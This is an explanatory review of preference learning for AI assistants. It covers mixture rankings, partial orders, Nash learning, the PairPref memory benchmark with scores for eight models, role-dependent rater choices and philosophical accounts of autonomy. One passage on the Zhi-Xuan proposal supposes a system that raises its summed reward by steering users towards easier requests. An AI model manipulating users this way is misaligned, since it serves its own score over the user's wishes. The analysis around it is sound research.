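A mixture model fits several complete rankings and estimates how often each one is in use. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, add an allowance for random answers:

P(A chosen over B) = Σ wₖ [αₖ/2 + (1 − αₖ) σ(rₖ(A) − rₖ(B))]

αₖ is the share of choices under ranking k that are coin tosses. Most of the data are choices by language models. Seven models each compared every pair among 50 jokes, 50 people whom a runaway car might kill, 50 cities by population and 50 isotopes by half-life. Even when the researchers varied the wording and reversed the order of the options, one ranking with independent noise could not account for most of the results. The mixture predicted held-out choices better than the ordinary model.

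Human choices in the Moral Machine, an online experiment with the car dilemmas, gave an estimate of 2.57 effective rankings. This measure counts two equally common rankings as 2 and gives less weight to rare ones. The data pool many people's answers, so the figure could reflect differences between people even if no one has more than one ranking.

A good fit from several rankings is also weak evidence that each ranking expresses a set of values. Qwen 2.5 14B had an effective 4.48 rankings for half-lives, which are matters of fact. Different mistakes or half-remembered facts could produce that number. In tests on artificial data, the method recovered up to four rankings reliably and did worse with five, so estimates close to five call for particular caution.

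Even a correct mixture doesn't by itself identify which role a rater is in. If she is in each role half the time, it predicts she will pick A with probability 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.55, the same as the pooled model. The mixture becomes useful when other choices from the same sitting, or something in the prompt, indicate which ranking applies.

A rater may also have no ranking of A against B in any role. *Hierarchical Partial-Order Models for Ranking* (Li, Nicholls and colleagues, 2026) allows two options to be incomparable. Each option has several scores, and one option beats another only if it is higher on all of them. Suppose A scores 3 for ambition and 1 for family, B scores 1 and 3, and a vague answer D scores 0 on both. A and B each beat D, but neither beats the other. When someone has to rank all three, the simplest version of the model puts A above B half the time.

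An ordinary reward model would learn from those choices that A and B are equally good. If A then improved slightly, to 3.2 and 1.1, the model would have to rank it above B. Under a partial order, the improved A beats the old A but remains incomparable with B. For example, a daughter torn between a career and her parents may well still be torn if the career offers a slightly higher salary.

The Oxford-led team arranges these partial orders in a hierarchy, with one for what all groups share and one for each group. The groups could be raters or roles. The team also extends the model to infer group labels when they are missing. The researchers report better predictions than existing models on data that include pairwise judgements of sounds, though fitting partial orders requires much more computation as the number of options grows.

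### Predicting choices without scores

A general preference model takes both answers as input and estimates the probability that one wins. It can therefore learn that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, which no set of scores can represent. But without scores, developers have nothing to maximise. Nash learning solves this by treating training as a game in which two language models each try to write the answer people prefer:

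π* = arg max over π₁ of min over π₂ of P(π₁ beats π₂)

The solution is a Nash equilibrium, a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. If three answers form a cycle in which each beats the next in two thirds of comparisons, the equilibrium policy gives each answer a third of the time.

In the earlier example with unequal roles, A beat B 70% of the time, B beat C 70% and C beat A 60%, and the Bradley–Terry model ranked A first. At the equilibrium, the chatbot gives A 40% of the time, B 20% and C 40%, and each answer wins half the time on average against this mix. But as a daughter, the rater ranks B first, C second and A last, so the chatbot would give her B, her favourite, 20% of the time and A, her least favourite, 40%. If the formula contained her role, the chatbot could give her B every time.

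*Magnetic Preference Optimization* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) addresses a practical problem with this approach. Under some earlier algorithms, a model in training circles around the equilibrium, and developers get close to it only by averaging many saved copies. The new method pulls the model towards a reference copy, which it updates periodically. In theory, the final model then converges to the equilibrium without averaging, and the researchers report substantial improvements in tests with language models. Their formula depends only on the prompt and the two answers, so it ignores roles, as the example above does.

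Nash methods can take context into account. In *Context-Dependent Agent Evaluation with Orthogonal Equilibrium Learning*, Ma, Feuerriegel and colleagues (2026) rank AI agents, not individual answers, by computing a separate equilibrium for each context, which may be a task, a language or a user group. Because people see only a few agents in each context, the method corrects for which ones they saw. It requires every relevant set of agents to have some chance of appearing. The researchers report more robust results on simulated and real data. If user groups are defined by nationality and people's roles aren't recorded, a group's equilibrium still combines preferences that the same person expressed in different roles.

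### Whether assistants know when a preference applies

A chatbot that remembers a user's preferences must also decide when to apply them. A user who likes very spicy food may want something milder when she shares a meal. *PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) tests whether assistants make this distinction, using 1,227 pairs of situations built around 45 preferences. The preference and the request are the same in both situations of a pair, but the preference should guide the answer in only one.

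In one example, the user has a remembered preference for food so hot that it numbs the mouth, and she asks, "What should I order?" In the first situation, she is choosing dinner only for herself. In the second, she is sharing a bowl with someone who has been hiccuping after trying the table sauce. Across all the examples, the situations fall into eight categories.

| What changes | Pairs |
|---|---|
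| Who benefits | 296 |
| Companions | 205 |
| Physical state | 191 |
| Occasion | 163 |
| Time available | 136 |
| Resources | 110 |
| Emotional state | 72 |
| The user's role | 54 |

The test has two tracks. In the selection track, the assistant picks from four replies. One follows the preference, one departs from it and says so, one departs from it silently, and one answers an unrelated question. In the writing track, the assistant writes its own reply, and another model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, judges whether the reply uses the preference and suits the situation. The assistant always receives the relevant preference with 15 other memories. The researchers tested eight models. All figures are percentages except the difference, which is in percentage points.

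| Model | Selection: follows preference when it fits | Selection: follows it when it doesn't | Difference | Selection: right in both situations | Writing: uses preference in both | Writing: both answers appropriate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 76.4 | 11.5 | 64.9 | 66.4 | 88.7 | 9.3 |
| Kimi K3 | 76.0 | 18.3 | 57.6 | 59.5 | 83.6 | 10.6 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 71.2 | 14.7 | 56.6 | 57.9 | 71.0 | 17.9 |
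| GLM-5.3 | 75.1 | 18.4 | 56.6 | 58.4 | 90.8 | 5.7 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 78.9 | 22.9 | 56.0 | 57.9 | 75.1 | 18.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 76.4 | 23.0 | 53.5 | 55.2 | 81.3 | 13.5 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 71.6 | 20.3 | 51.3 | 54.1 | 81.2 | 12.7 |
| Grok 4.6 | 75.1 | 57.4 | 17.7 | 23.6 | 92.0 | 3.6 |

Seven of the eight models usually picked a suitable reply, but all eight used the preference in both situations when they wrote their own. Claude Opus 5 did so in 89.2% of the pairs for which it had selected suitable replies both times. In one pair, the user drinks only hand-poured coffee but has just enough credit for the self-service urn. The model chose ordinary drip coffee in the selection track, but when it wrote its own reply, it told the user to skip the urn and walk to another shop later.

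A stricter instruction, which explained that a true preference may not apply, had mixed effects. In the writing track, GPT-6 Astra's share of pairs with two appropriate answers rose from 17.9% to 26.8%, while DeepSeek V4 Pro's fell from 13.5% to 11.9%. In the selection track, the instruction made seven of the eight models less likely to follow the preference when they should.

The low writing scores call for some caution. The researchers excluded any pair in which the assistant hedged by recommending one thing if the user was alone and another if she had company, although such an answer can be sensible. Nobody checked the automatic judge's verdicts on written answers against human ones. Two people did check 200 pairs, about half of them after revisions. They agreed with each other on which situation called for the preference in 196 pairs, but in 16 of these, all revised, they chose the opposite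 situation from the original labels. Where the preference should apply, both accepted the reply that followed it in only 78.5% of pairs. The models followed the preference there 71 to 79% of the time, so some of their apparent errors may be reasonable rejections of the reply.

*PairPref* tests whether an assistant can use a known preference when it applies and set it aside when it doesn't. The researchers hold each preference fixed, so the benchmark doesn't test whether people's preferences change with their roles. For example, the woman at the noodle shop still likes numbing food when she shares her bowl. The benchmark also doesn't test reward models or how developers train them. GPT-5.5, rather than real users, wrote the situations. Only 54 pairs change the user's role, which is too few to say much about any one model's performance in that category.

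### Testing the assumption with random roles

To test whether raters have one ranking for all their roles, developers could have the same people compare the same answers under randomly assigned roles. A rater with a job and living parents might judge answers about moving abroad sometimes as a professional and sometimes as a daughter, with several days between repeats so that she doesn't answer from memory. Random assignment prevents the time of day or the difficulty of a question from systematically favouring one role.

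Suppose the raters make 100 comparisons of A and B in each role, and pick A 90 times as professionals and 20 times as daughters or sons. Developers can then compare how well separate scores and a pooled score fit the choices, by adding up the logarithms of the probabilities that each model gave to what happened:

separate scores: 90 ln 0.9 + 10 ln 0.1 + 20 ln 0.2 + 80 ln 0.8 = −82.5

pooled score: 110 ln 0.55 + 90 ln 0.45 = −137.6

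likelihood-ratio statistic: 2 × (137.6 − 82.5) ≈ 110

Separate scores for each role always fit at least as well as a common score, because the two scores can be equal. They add one parameter, so the test has one degree of freedom. If role made no difference and the choices were independent, the statistic would exceed 3.84 only 5% of the time, so 110 would be overwhelming evidence against a common score.

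Real choices by the same person are not independent. In the extreme case, ten raters each make ten comparisons in each of two roles and always repeat their first choice in that role. The 200 choices then contain only 20 independent observations, and the statistic falls to 11, which is still evidence against a common score but much weaker. Developers can account for this by calculating how much each rater's choices shift between roles and treating the rater as the unit of analysis. They should also check the result on new comparisons, because a model with more parameters can fit noise.

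*Activating the Annotator* (2026) shows how much the unit of analysis can matter. The researchers prompted some raters to draw on their own experience before judging texts. These raters grounded 50.8% of their written reasons in their own position, such as a personal episode or group membership, compared with 20.8% in the control group. The p-value was about 0.000002 when the researchers counted each reason separately, but 0.041 when they analysed the data by participant.

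The test should also have raters judge some pairs twice in the same role, to show how often their choices change even when the role doesn't. If all raters resembled the one in the example, they would agree with themselves 82% of the time as professionals and 68% as daughters, but only 26% across roles. Ghafouri and colleagues examined answers that people had scored inconsistently, and classified all the cases with generic content as showing no preference and most of those with value-laden content as showing preferences formed on the spot. Questions about family and work are therefore more suitable than greetings, and raters should be able to say they have no preference.

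Even if the effect is large, a rater told to judge "as a daughter" may be reporting what she thinks daughters are supposed to want. In a pilot for *EMPA* (2026), a test of empathetic chatbots, raters struggled to adopt unfamiliar personas, such as elite climbers or people with rare diseases, and their ratings became stereotyped role-play. Developers can reduce this problem by assigning each rater only roles she holds. They could also ask her to write about a recent day at work or with her parents before she starts rating, without telling her how to judge. However, neither method reproduces the experience of a daughter whose father is waiting for her decision.

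Language models are a poor substitute for human raters in this test. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) describes an experiment in which a language model judged which of two start-up business models was more likely to succeed. Its choices differed by 85 percentage points depending on whether it was given the role of founder or environmental activist. This shows how strongly a role instruction can steer a language model, but not whether real founders and activists would disagree as much.

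If the test finds a difference, developers can still keep a single ranking by treating "A, judged as a daughter" as a separate option, but a reward model can use that ranking only if they record the role.

### Sparse data and stereotypes

Splitting data by role leaves fewer comparisons for each score. This hardly matters when roles make a large difference, but it makes small differences hard to detect. If raters pick A over B 54% of the time in one role and 46% in another, developers would need about 300 independent comparisons of that pair in each role for an observed difference of that size to be statistically significant. Most datasets have only one comparison per pair.

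Models can compensate by sharing information between contexts. *Context-Continuous Preference Learning for Exoskeleton Personalization* (2026) describes three approaches for wearable robots that people adjust by comparing settings. A pooled model gives a setting the same score in every context, and independent models learn each context from scratch. In a third model, a comparison in one context also affects predictions in similar ones, and the designers set how quickly this influence fades as contexts become less alike. This suits contexts on a numerical scale, but it is much less obvious whether "daughter" is closer to "sister" or to "carer", and a poor choice would spread errors between roles.

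Pooling data by role or culture can also lead to stereotyping. Suppose daughters in the training data pick B 80% of the time, but one woman would pick A. A model given only the label "daughter" will usually give her the wrong advice, and may recommend a duty she has rejected. National labels are especially crude, because differences between countries accounted for little of the variation in how people said they made decisions.

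Developers can reduce the risk by recording relevant facts, such as whether a brother lives near the parents, and by letting a person's own choices override the average for her group. Latent-variable models go further because they need no demographic labels, but they may still learn a numerical stand-in for gender or nationality, which is harder to notice than a label. Developers would have to check whether people who are unusual for their group get worse predictions than others, and that check requires some information about groups.

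### Privacy, false statements and conflicting roles

A record of someone's role often describes other people as well. A prompt that says a user's father has had a stroke contains his medical information, which she may have shared without his knowledge. Leaving out the description doesn't remove the privacy problem, because even a short list of choices can reveal a good deal about a person. Pitis and colleagues inferred artificial users' profiles from 32 comparisons and predicted those users' choices with 76.2% accuracy, close to the 80.3% they reached with the true profiles.

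Developers can keep a context for only one conversation, ask for the relevant fact without the story behind it, and let users delete what a model has inferred. They should also test what the system does with the information it keeps. Lu and colleagues describe benchmarks for this, including *CIMemories*, which tests whether an assistant shares the personal details a task requires and withholds the rest, and *HUSH-Bench*, which tests whether it brings up sensitive history uninvited. An assistant could do well on *PairPref* and badly on these, because *PairPref* tests what the assistant advises, not what it discloses.

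Users may also misstate their situation. Some will lie, for instance by claiming to be a doctor to get an answer meant for doctors. Others will be wrong, like a daughter who thinks her parents expect more of her than they do. A model can allow for doubt by weighting the possible contexts. If there is a 90% chance that the user is asking as a daughter and a 10% chance that she is asking as a professional, the weighted gap is

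0.9 × (−1.39) + 0.1 × 2.20 = −1.03

B stays ahead, but by a smaller margin. This calculation assumes that a point of score means the same in both roles. When a false claim about the user's role would mainly affect her, as with career advice, an assistant can usually take her word for it or ask a question. Developers shouldn't let an unverified role give access to the answer if a false claim could endanger others.

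A person can have two roles at once, which is different from being unsure which role applies. When a manager's brother applies for a job, for example, she is both a manager and a sister. An explicit-context model has a score for each role but no rule for combining them. Pitis and colleagues mention several possible rules, including Borda count, average utility and a jury of chosen perspectives, but don't choose one. Averaging the scores would let the role with the larger score gaps between options dominate, even though those gaps may be larger only because raters judged more consistently in that role.

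Developers could treat "manager and sister" as a separate context and have people who have faced such conflicts compare answers. The model could then predict their choices without combining two separate scores. But new combinations would keep appearing, and each would need its own data. And if most managers favour the brother, even a model that predicted every choice correctly would learn to favour him too, whether or not the other applicants have a fair complaint.

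## Alternatives based on roles, shared standards and joint judgement

Even a complete record of managers' roles would leave out the other applicants' side. Some researchers therefore want to change what a system learns, not only what its reward model takes as input. They propose systems that learn what a role requires, what everyone affected could accept, or what a group decides after discussion.

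### The argument for standards

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that an AI system should meet standards suited to its social role, and that the people it affects should agree on those standards. One can accept some steps of the argument without accepting the rest.

This alternative starts from the claim that people construct their preferences out of values, norms and reasons. On this view, a preference is evidence of what someone values, but it isn't what a system should ultimately serve. The reasons behind a choice matter because people who agree in one case for different reasons may disagree in another. In the job-abroad example, Anna picked answer B because she puts parents before careers, and Ben picked it because he wanted advice the user's family could accept. If another user's parents are urging her to go, Ben's reason favours A,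 while Anna's may still favour B.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues then argue that a person has no single set of preferences for a system to match. Preferences adapt to what is available, and people also change them on purpose, for instance by practising an art form to appreciate it. A system could instead serve the preferences a person would have if she knew more. This works for a daughter who discovers that her parents expect less help than she thought, but not if she puts family first before moving abroad and career first after five years there, because neither view is necessarily better informed than the other.

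Another repair is to let her utility depend on other people's wishes or on norms, as the guilt formula does. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept this as a partial solution, but object that it treats the influence of an oppressive norm like any other influence. The objection is sound, but it shows only that someone has to judge which influences should count. A developer could make that judgement and still train on the preferences that remain.

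Giving the system a separate score for each context creates a further difficulty if it also adds up its scores over time:

U = R(s₁, c₁) + R(s₂, c₂) + … + R(s_T, c_T)

Here s is the state of the world and c is the context, such as the user's current request. If some requests are easier to satisfy, the system can raise its total by steering the user towards them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest giving the system no preference between histories with different contexts. It would try to do well at whatever the user asks but have no reason to influence the request. They add that nobody yet knows how to build this at scale.

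Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also claim that developers already train on standards without describing it that way. A rater who says which answer follows the instructions better is judging how good it is as an answer of that kind, and needn't want it for herself. The claim holds for InstructGPT, but not for every dataset. Describing ratings as judgements rather than preferences also doesn't change how they are combined. If most raters overlook a demeaning stereotype, a model that pools their judgements of harm will learn not to penalise it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would choose raters from among the people most exposed to the harm, or in some disputes give all the weight to whoever objects most strongly.

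For a general-purpose chatbot, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose the ideal of a good assistant. Such an assistant doesn't assume it knows what the user wants, and it recognises that some options may not be comparable. It gives her values priority over a passing request, lets those values change, and considers other people's interests. Asked about the job abroad, it would probably give something like answer C, the list of practical questions, and leave the decision to her. A user who wanted a recommendation might find that evasive. Ranking her values above her requests is also risky, because a company could use the same principle to overrule her. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues don't claim to have a definitive list of a good assistant's qualities, and think society will have to settle it.

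### Agreement among the people affected

The last step concerns who sets the standards. In an example from Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, a developer asks users whether they would enjoy a language model that can generate copyrighted short stories, and most say yes. Pooling their answers may measure enjoyment fairly, but it ignores the writers. The developer could instead give copyright holders a veto, on the principle that nobody affected by a rule should be able to reasonably reject it. This test comes from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon and belongs to contractualism, the view that moral principles get their authority from agreement.

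Zhi-Xuan and colleagues expect people to agree on limits and principles more easily than on one scale for ranking all outcomes. They suggest that where people can't agree, developers can use the standards those people would accept if they negotiated, or each party can run its own system if it hardly affects outsiders. Where disagreement is dangerous, they see reason to hope for at least minimal safety rules.

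The first of these brings back much of the difficulty, because someone has to predict what people would accept, and a hypothetical negotiation leaves no record to check the prediction against. Separate systems don't help the daughter's family, because her decision affects her parents whichever chatbot she consults. The starting position also matters. If a fair agreement only has to leave everyone better off than before, a daughter with no income of her own will have to settle for little. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that such bargaining theories require a fair starting point, and they lean towards the stricter demand that a standard be justifiable to each person.

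### Relationships, appropriateness and thick values

A standard may come partly from the relationship. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2025) sorts what people expect of a relationship into four functions. Care means helping according to need, without expecting repayment. Transaction means keeping track of benefits and returning them. Hierarchy coordinates people with unequal authority, and mating covers sexual partnership. A parent and a young child have a relationship of care and hierarchy, while friends usually care for each other and avoid keeping track of favours. In a US sample, these norms predicted moral judgements of behaviour better than genetic relatedness or social closeness did.

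Earp and colleagues describe a user who tells a chatbot that she is lonely and depressed and has nobody to talk to. The chatbot replies that it can't discuss her personal life and suggests she look elsewhere. This reply would look like a fault in a wellness app's mental health screener, but it might be a sensible limit for a maths tutor. A comparison can therefore leave out context about the chatbot's own role, as well as the rater's and the user's.

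Knowing the norms of a role doesn't settle whether a system should follow them. Earp and colleagues stress that their model describes what people expect, not whether those expectations are desirable. They also point out that a company runs the chatbot. An update to the companion app Replika made its chatbot stop returning users' sexual advances, which changed the relationship without users having a say. A daughter who talks to a chatbot as she would to a family friend is also dealing with a business that may gain if she keeps talking.

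Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, doubt that society has a shared goal for AI to discover. They think people who disagree deeply can live together because they have norms, laws and courts for handling conflict, and that an AI system should learn to behave appropriately in a given community. They would let communities adapt their own models, since an assistant for a comedy writer needs different rules from one for a kindergarten teacher.

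Their account also explains why averaging over a person's roles can go wrong. Suppose a man belongs to a whisky club that favours smoky varieties and to a group that forbids alcohol. The second group has no view on which whisky is better, so its approval and the club's can't be added on a common scale. He follows one group's standards in some settings and the other's elsewhere. The manager whose brother applies for a job can't separate her roles this way, because both apply at once.

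In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) propose "thick models of value", which have more structure than a ranking or a written principle. A ranking doesn't show why someone puts career before relationships, and a written principle can be ambiguous. For example, if a student asks for the answers to a take-home exam, "be helpful" could mean supplying them, refusing so that the student learns, or explaining the concepts. Thick models limit what can count as a value and represent how values support one another, without fixing which values people should hold.

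Their main example is moral graph elicitation, a method that Oliver Klingefjord and colleagues developed. A language model interviews people about hard cases, such as how ChatGPT should help a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. It asks what the person would pay attention to in choosing a reply, such as whether it is kind or supportive. A comparison of two answers would instead record which side the person is on, and an open question might bring out a slogan. In the job-abroad case, a rater who picked B might attend to whether the user can keep a promise to her parents, while one who picked A might attend to whether she feels free to decide, and a third answer could satisfy both.

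It is hard to decide what to filter out. "I do what my father asks" could reflect a value, a family norm or pressure, and the sentence alone doesn't show which. A language model acting as the interviewer may also suggest the values it then records. Edelman and colleagues make a similar criticism of long conversations with chatbots, in which users may accept whatever the model proposes. They themselves describe thick models as "still mostly theoretical".

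| Proposal | What the system learns | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Zhi-Xuan and colleagues | Standards for its role that those affected could agree on | Who negotiates, and from what starting position |
| Earp and colleagues | What people expect of each kind of relationship | An expectation may be unjust |
| Leibo and colleagues | What a community finds appropriate in a setting | Someone has to speak for the community |
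| Edelman and colleagues | The values behind a choice and how they are connected | Telling values from pressure |

*Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026) makes the stronger claim that training on preferences cannot represent relational ethics at all. On this view, obligations grow out of a sustained relationship, and no preference pair captures them. This is right about a pair of answers without context. But a prompt can describe years of promises and favours, and a reward model could learn how people judge answers given that history. It would still be predicting what people think the daughter owes her parents, which doesn't establish that she owes it.

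A few authors apply Confucian and Ubuntu thought to these questions. Confucian role ethics centres on five relationships, including parent and child, and in this view living well means living one's roles well. Earp and colleagues infer that a Confucian might be wary of relationships with AI because it lacks the felt emotion and human connection that Confucians consider essential. *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning* (2025) asks how a system could learn role obligations that vary with context, but leaves the question for future work.

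Ubuntu, an African tradition, holds that people are persons through their relationships with others. *Beyond Abstract Compliance* (2026) draws on it to recommend that teachers, students and parents design learning pathways together when a school adopts AI. The paper acknowledges the complaint that Ubuntu is too ambiguous to be practical. *Socially Responsible Data for Large Multilingual Language Models* (2024) applies Ubuntu to the collection of training data. It warns that in some kinship groups, concern for communal welfare has restricted individual rights.

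### When a family judges together

The recommendation about schools calls for joint elicitation, in which a group discusses a question and gives one judgement, whereas standard training pools separate judgements. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) observes that newer methods make the pooling rule more explicit, but they still start from separate judgements.

The two procedures can give different results even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose a mother, a brother and a daughter all think the daughter should stay only if the parents need daily help and nobody else can give it.

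| | Parents need daily help | Only the daughter can give it | She should stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Brother | Yes | No | No |
| Daughter | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Pooling their conclusions gives A two votes to one, a gap of ln 2, or 0.69. If the family instead votes on each reason in turn, majorities will agree that the parents need daily help and that only the daughter can give it, so the family will conclude that she should stay. Philosophers call this conflict the discursive dilemma. Neither result is correct in general, but going through the reasons shows where the family disagrees, and the brother may have to explain who else would help.

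Talking can also change the judgements. If the daughter learns that her parents expect less care than she thought, her earlier comparison may be out of date. The family may also find an option that wasn't in the comparison, such as a job in a nearby city or a promise from the brother to visit every weekend. That promise could make A acceptable to people who had picked B on their own.

A discussion can also hide information. Suppose the mother, brother and daughter each privately favour A, and the father favours B. Pooling their private votes gives A three votes in four and a reward gap of ln 3, about 1.10. If the father speaks first and each of the others assumes the rest agree with him, the family may report a unanimous B. A dataset that recorded only that result would look the same if the family had talked freely and changed its mind.

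Leibo and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Michael Henry Tessler and others that combines private and joint judgement. A language model drafted a group statement from opinions that members had written individually. Members could criticise the draft, and the model revised it. The researchers used reward models and a voting rule over members' rankings to choose between drafts. Each member communicated with the model separately, so nobody had to object in front of the others. Leibo and colleagues think the method might help to run larger citizens' assemblies.

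They also report an earlier experiment by Raphael Koster and others, in which players of a small economic game voted on ways to redistribute money. A system trained on simulated votes found a policy that won a majority among new players. This experiment pooled votes, since the players didn't have to reach a judgement together. Tessler's procedure comes closer to joint elicitation, but agreeing on a statement in an experiment is easier than agreeing on who will look after one's parents.

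To use joint judgements in training, developers could have each member of a family compare two answers privately, then have the family compare them together, and then ask each member again in private. If a daughter picks A, joins the family in choosing B and picks B again afterwards, the discussion may have persuaded her. If she goes back to A, she went along with the group without coming to prefer B, though she may still believe that the group should decide.

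### Why she might choose B in front of her parents

A daughter might pick B when her parents are in the room and A when she is alone. Neither choice is by definition her real preference. Other people can still influence her when she is alone. Leibo and colleagues argue that people acquire most of their tastes from those around them, so when she picks A she may be following friends or colleagues who admire ambition. Her parents' presence could remind her of something she cares about and tends to forget, or it could stop her from saying what she thinks.

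She may defer to her parents because she thinks their wishes should count in a decision that affects them. This endorsed deference can express what she wants, since she wants their view to count. She can consistently say that she would enjoy the job more and that she wants advice based on B. Or she may defer out of habit, without having asked herself whether she should. She may also fear a sanction, such as her father's anger or the loss of money for her studies.

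In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), the economist Timur Kuran studied people who misrepresent what they want because of perceived social pressure, which he called preference falsification. On his account, a person weighs the satisfaction of speaking honestly against the harm to her reputation. Suppose honesty is worth 3 to the daughter and her parents' disapproval would take away 5. Leaving aside any effect on the decision itself, she says B in front of them and A in private. Kuran was mainly concerned with public opinion, where one voice hardly affects the outcome. In a family of four, her voice may decide it, so misrepresenting her preference can also lose her the job.

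Concealment and fear often occur together, but either can occur without the other. A daughter may obey her parents because they would cut her off, even though they know she wants to leave. Another may hide her wish to leave to spare her parents worry, without fearing punishment. The table gives evidence that would help distinguish between the explanations.

| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
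|---|---|
| Endorsed deference | With time to think and no penalty for refusing, she still wants advice that follows her parents' wishes |
| Habit | She can't at first say why she picked B, and reconsiders when someone asks |
| Fear of sanction | She picks A openly once her parents can no longer punish her |
| Concealed preference | She tells someone she trusts that she wants A, and doesn't want her parents to find out |

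No single question settles the matter. Someone who defers to her parents out of habit may endorse deferring once she thinks about it, and someone who defers out of fear may claim to endorse it. Repeating the comparison in private shows whether having an audience changes her answer, but not whether she would want an assistant to set her parents' wishes aside. Developers would have to ask that separately, also in private: "When you ask for advice about this, how much weight should your parents' wishes have?"

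### The case for asking people alone

A strict individualist would use the private choice, and can do so without claiming that people are independent of their families. A secret ballot is valuable even to voters who discuss politics at dinner every night, because nobody else can see how they voted and punish them for it. If developers train on the choices people make in front of relatives, those relatives gain influence over the advice that other daughters receive.

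Privacy can protect someone even when her parents are in the room. Before she answers, she tosses a coin that only she can see. If it lands heads, she picks A whatever she thinks, and if it lands tails, she answers honestly. Her parents can't infer from an A that she wants to leave. If 70% of a large group of daughters pick A under these rules, then

0.5 + 0.5 × (share who honestly pick A) = 0.7

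and the share is 40%. Developers learn what the group thinks without learning any one person's answer. The method only works if she trusts it, and if her parents don't resent the A all the same.

Individualists also have a strong objection to learning from roles. A role may distribute burdens unfairly while everyone involved considers the arrangement appropriate. Leibo and colleagues call such cases pathological appropriateness. They cite research by Linda Babcock and others, who found that women are more likely than men to volunteer for necessary but unrewarding tasks, to be asked to do them, and to say yes. A system that learned what is appropriate from this behaviour would keep giving the tasks to women.

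Training can make the imbalance much larger. Suppose raters pick B for 80% of daughters and 40% of sons in the same situation, and a developer includes the user's sex in the prompt. If both answers were equally likely at the start and the drift penalty is β = 0.1, the odds that the best attainable model gives B rather than A are

for daughters: (0.8/0.2)¹⁰ ≈ 1,050,000 to 1

for sons: (0.4/0.6)¹⁰ ≈ 1 to 58

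Almost every daughter is told she should stay, and about 98% of sons are told they should go. The role standard accurately summarizes the raters' choices, but it turns a tendency in those choices into a rule applied to nearly everyone.

Still, private elicitation can't remove what the daughter has already absorbed from her parents. If she has learned that her career matters less than her brother's, she will pick B in private too. Her private choice is also weak evidence of what her parents could reasonably ask of her. In the copyright example, asking users in private would still leave out the writers.

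### Relational autonomy and adaptive preferences

*Relational Autonomy* (2000), a collection of feminist essays edited by the philosophers Catriona Mackenzie and Natalie Stoljar, examines how people can govern their own lives while relationships shape who they are. On this approach, depending on others doesn't by itself make a choice less one's own. Someone can gain the confidence to decide from a supportive family or lose it in a domineering one.

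Philosophers disagree about what autonomy requires. On procedural accounts, it depends on how a person reached her decision. The daughter's choice of B is autonomous, whatever its content, if she has thought about deferring to her parents, could have refused, and stands by her choice. Stoljar argues that this isn't enough, because a woman may reflect carefully and still rely on an oppressive norm she has come to accept, for example that a good daughter has no plans of her own. On Stoljar's substantive account, a preference based on such a norm isn't autonomous. Others take a position in between, on which autonomy depends on whether a person trusts her own judgement and regards herself as entitled to a say.

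The substantive account covers cases that private elicitation misses, but it is harder for a developer to apply because someone has to decide which norms are oppressive. A company might dismiss a whole community's values because of a stereotype. The procedural account avoids that danger, but using it means accepting some choices that injustice has shaped.

An adaptive preference is one that a person has formed by adjusting to poor options. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum for the idea. Such preferences are a reason to distrust choices as a measure of how well someone's life is going. Serene Khader, in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), warns against treating people who have them as unable to think for themselves. On her account, a preference may be adaptive if it conflicts with basic flourishing, such as health and safety, if the person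 formed it under bad conditions, and if the person would probably give it up under better ones.

By this test, giving up medical care so that a brother can have it would be suspect, but staying near one's parents isn't suspect in itself, since many people flourish that way. Khader also distinguishes a distorted preference from a sensible bargain. A daughter with no savings who stays because her parents pay the rent may see her situation clearly and be choosing the best option she has. A developer would misread her by concluding either that she places little value on a career or that she had been brainwashed.

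The accounts would have a designer record different things.

| Account | What a designer would record |
|---|---|
| Individualist | Her private choice, and whether anyone could see or later demand her answer |
| Procedural autonomy | Her reasons, whether she could refuse safely, and whether she stands by the choice later |
| Substantive autonomy | The norms she relies on, and whether she thinks her own plans deserve weight |
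| Khader on adaptive preferences | Her basic needs, the options she really had, and whether her choice changes when they improve |

Nobody could collect all this information for every comparison, and much of it is more sensitive than the choice itself. A smaller study could collect it with the participants' consent and show how often the accounts lead to different conclusions. They would do so, for example, for a daughter who has thought hard, could leave safely, and picks B both alone and with her parents because she believes sons' careers come first. The individualist and the procedural theorist would accept her choice. Stoljar would deny that it is autonomous. Khader would ask whether staying harms her basic flourishing and, if it did, would want someone to talk with her about it before trying to change anything.
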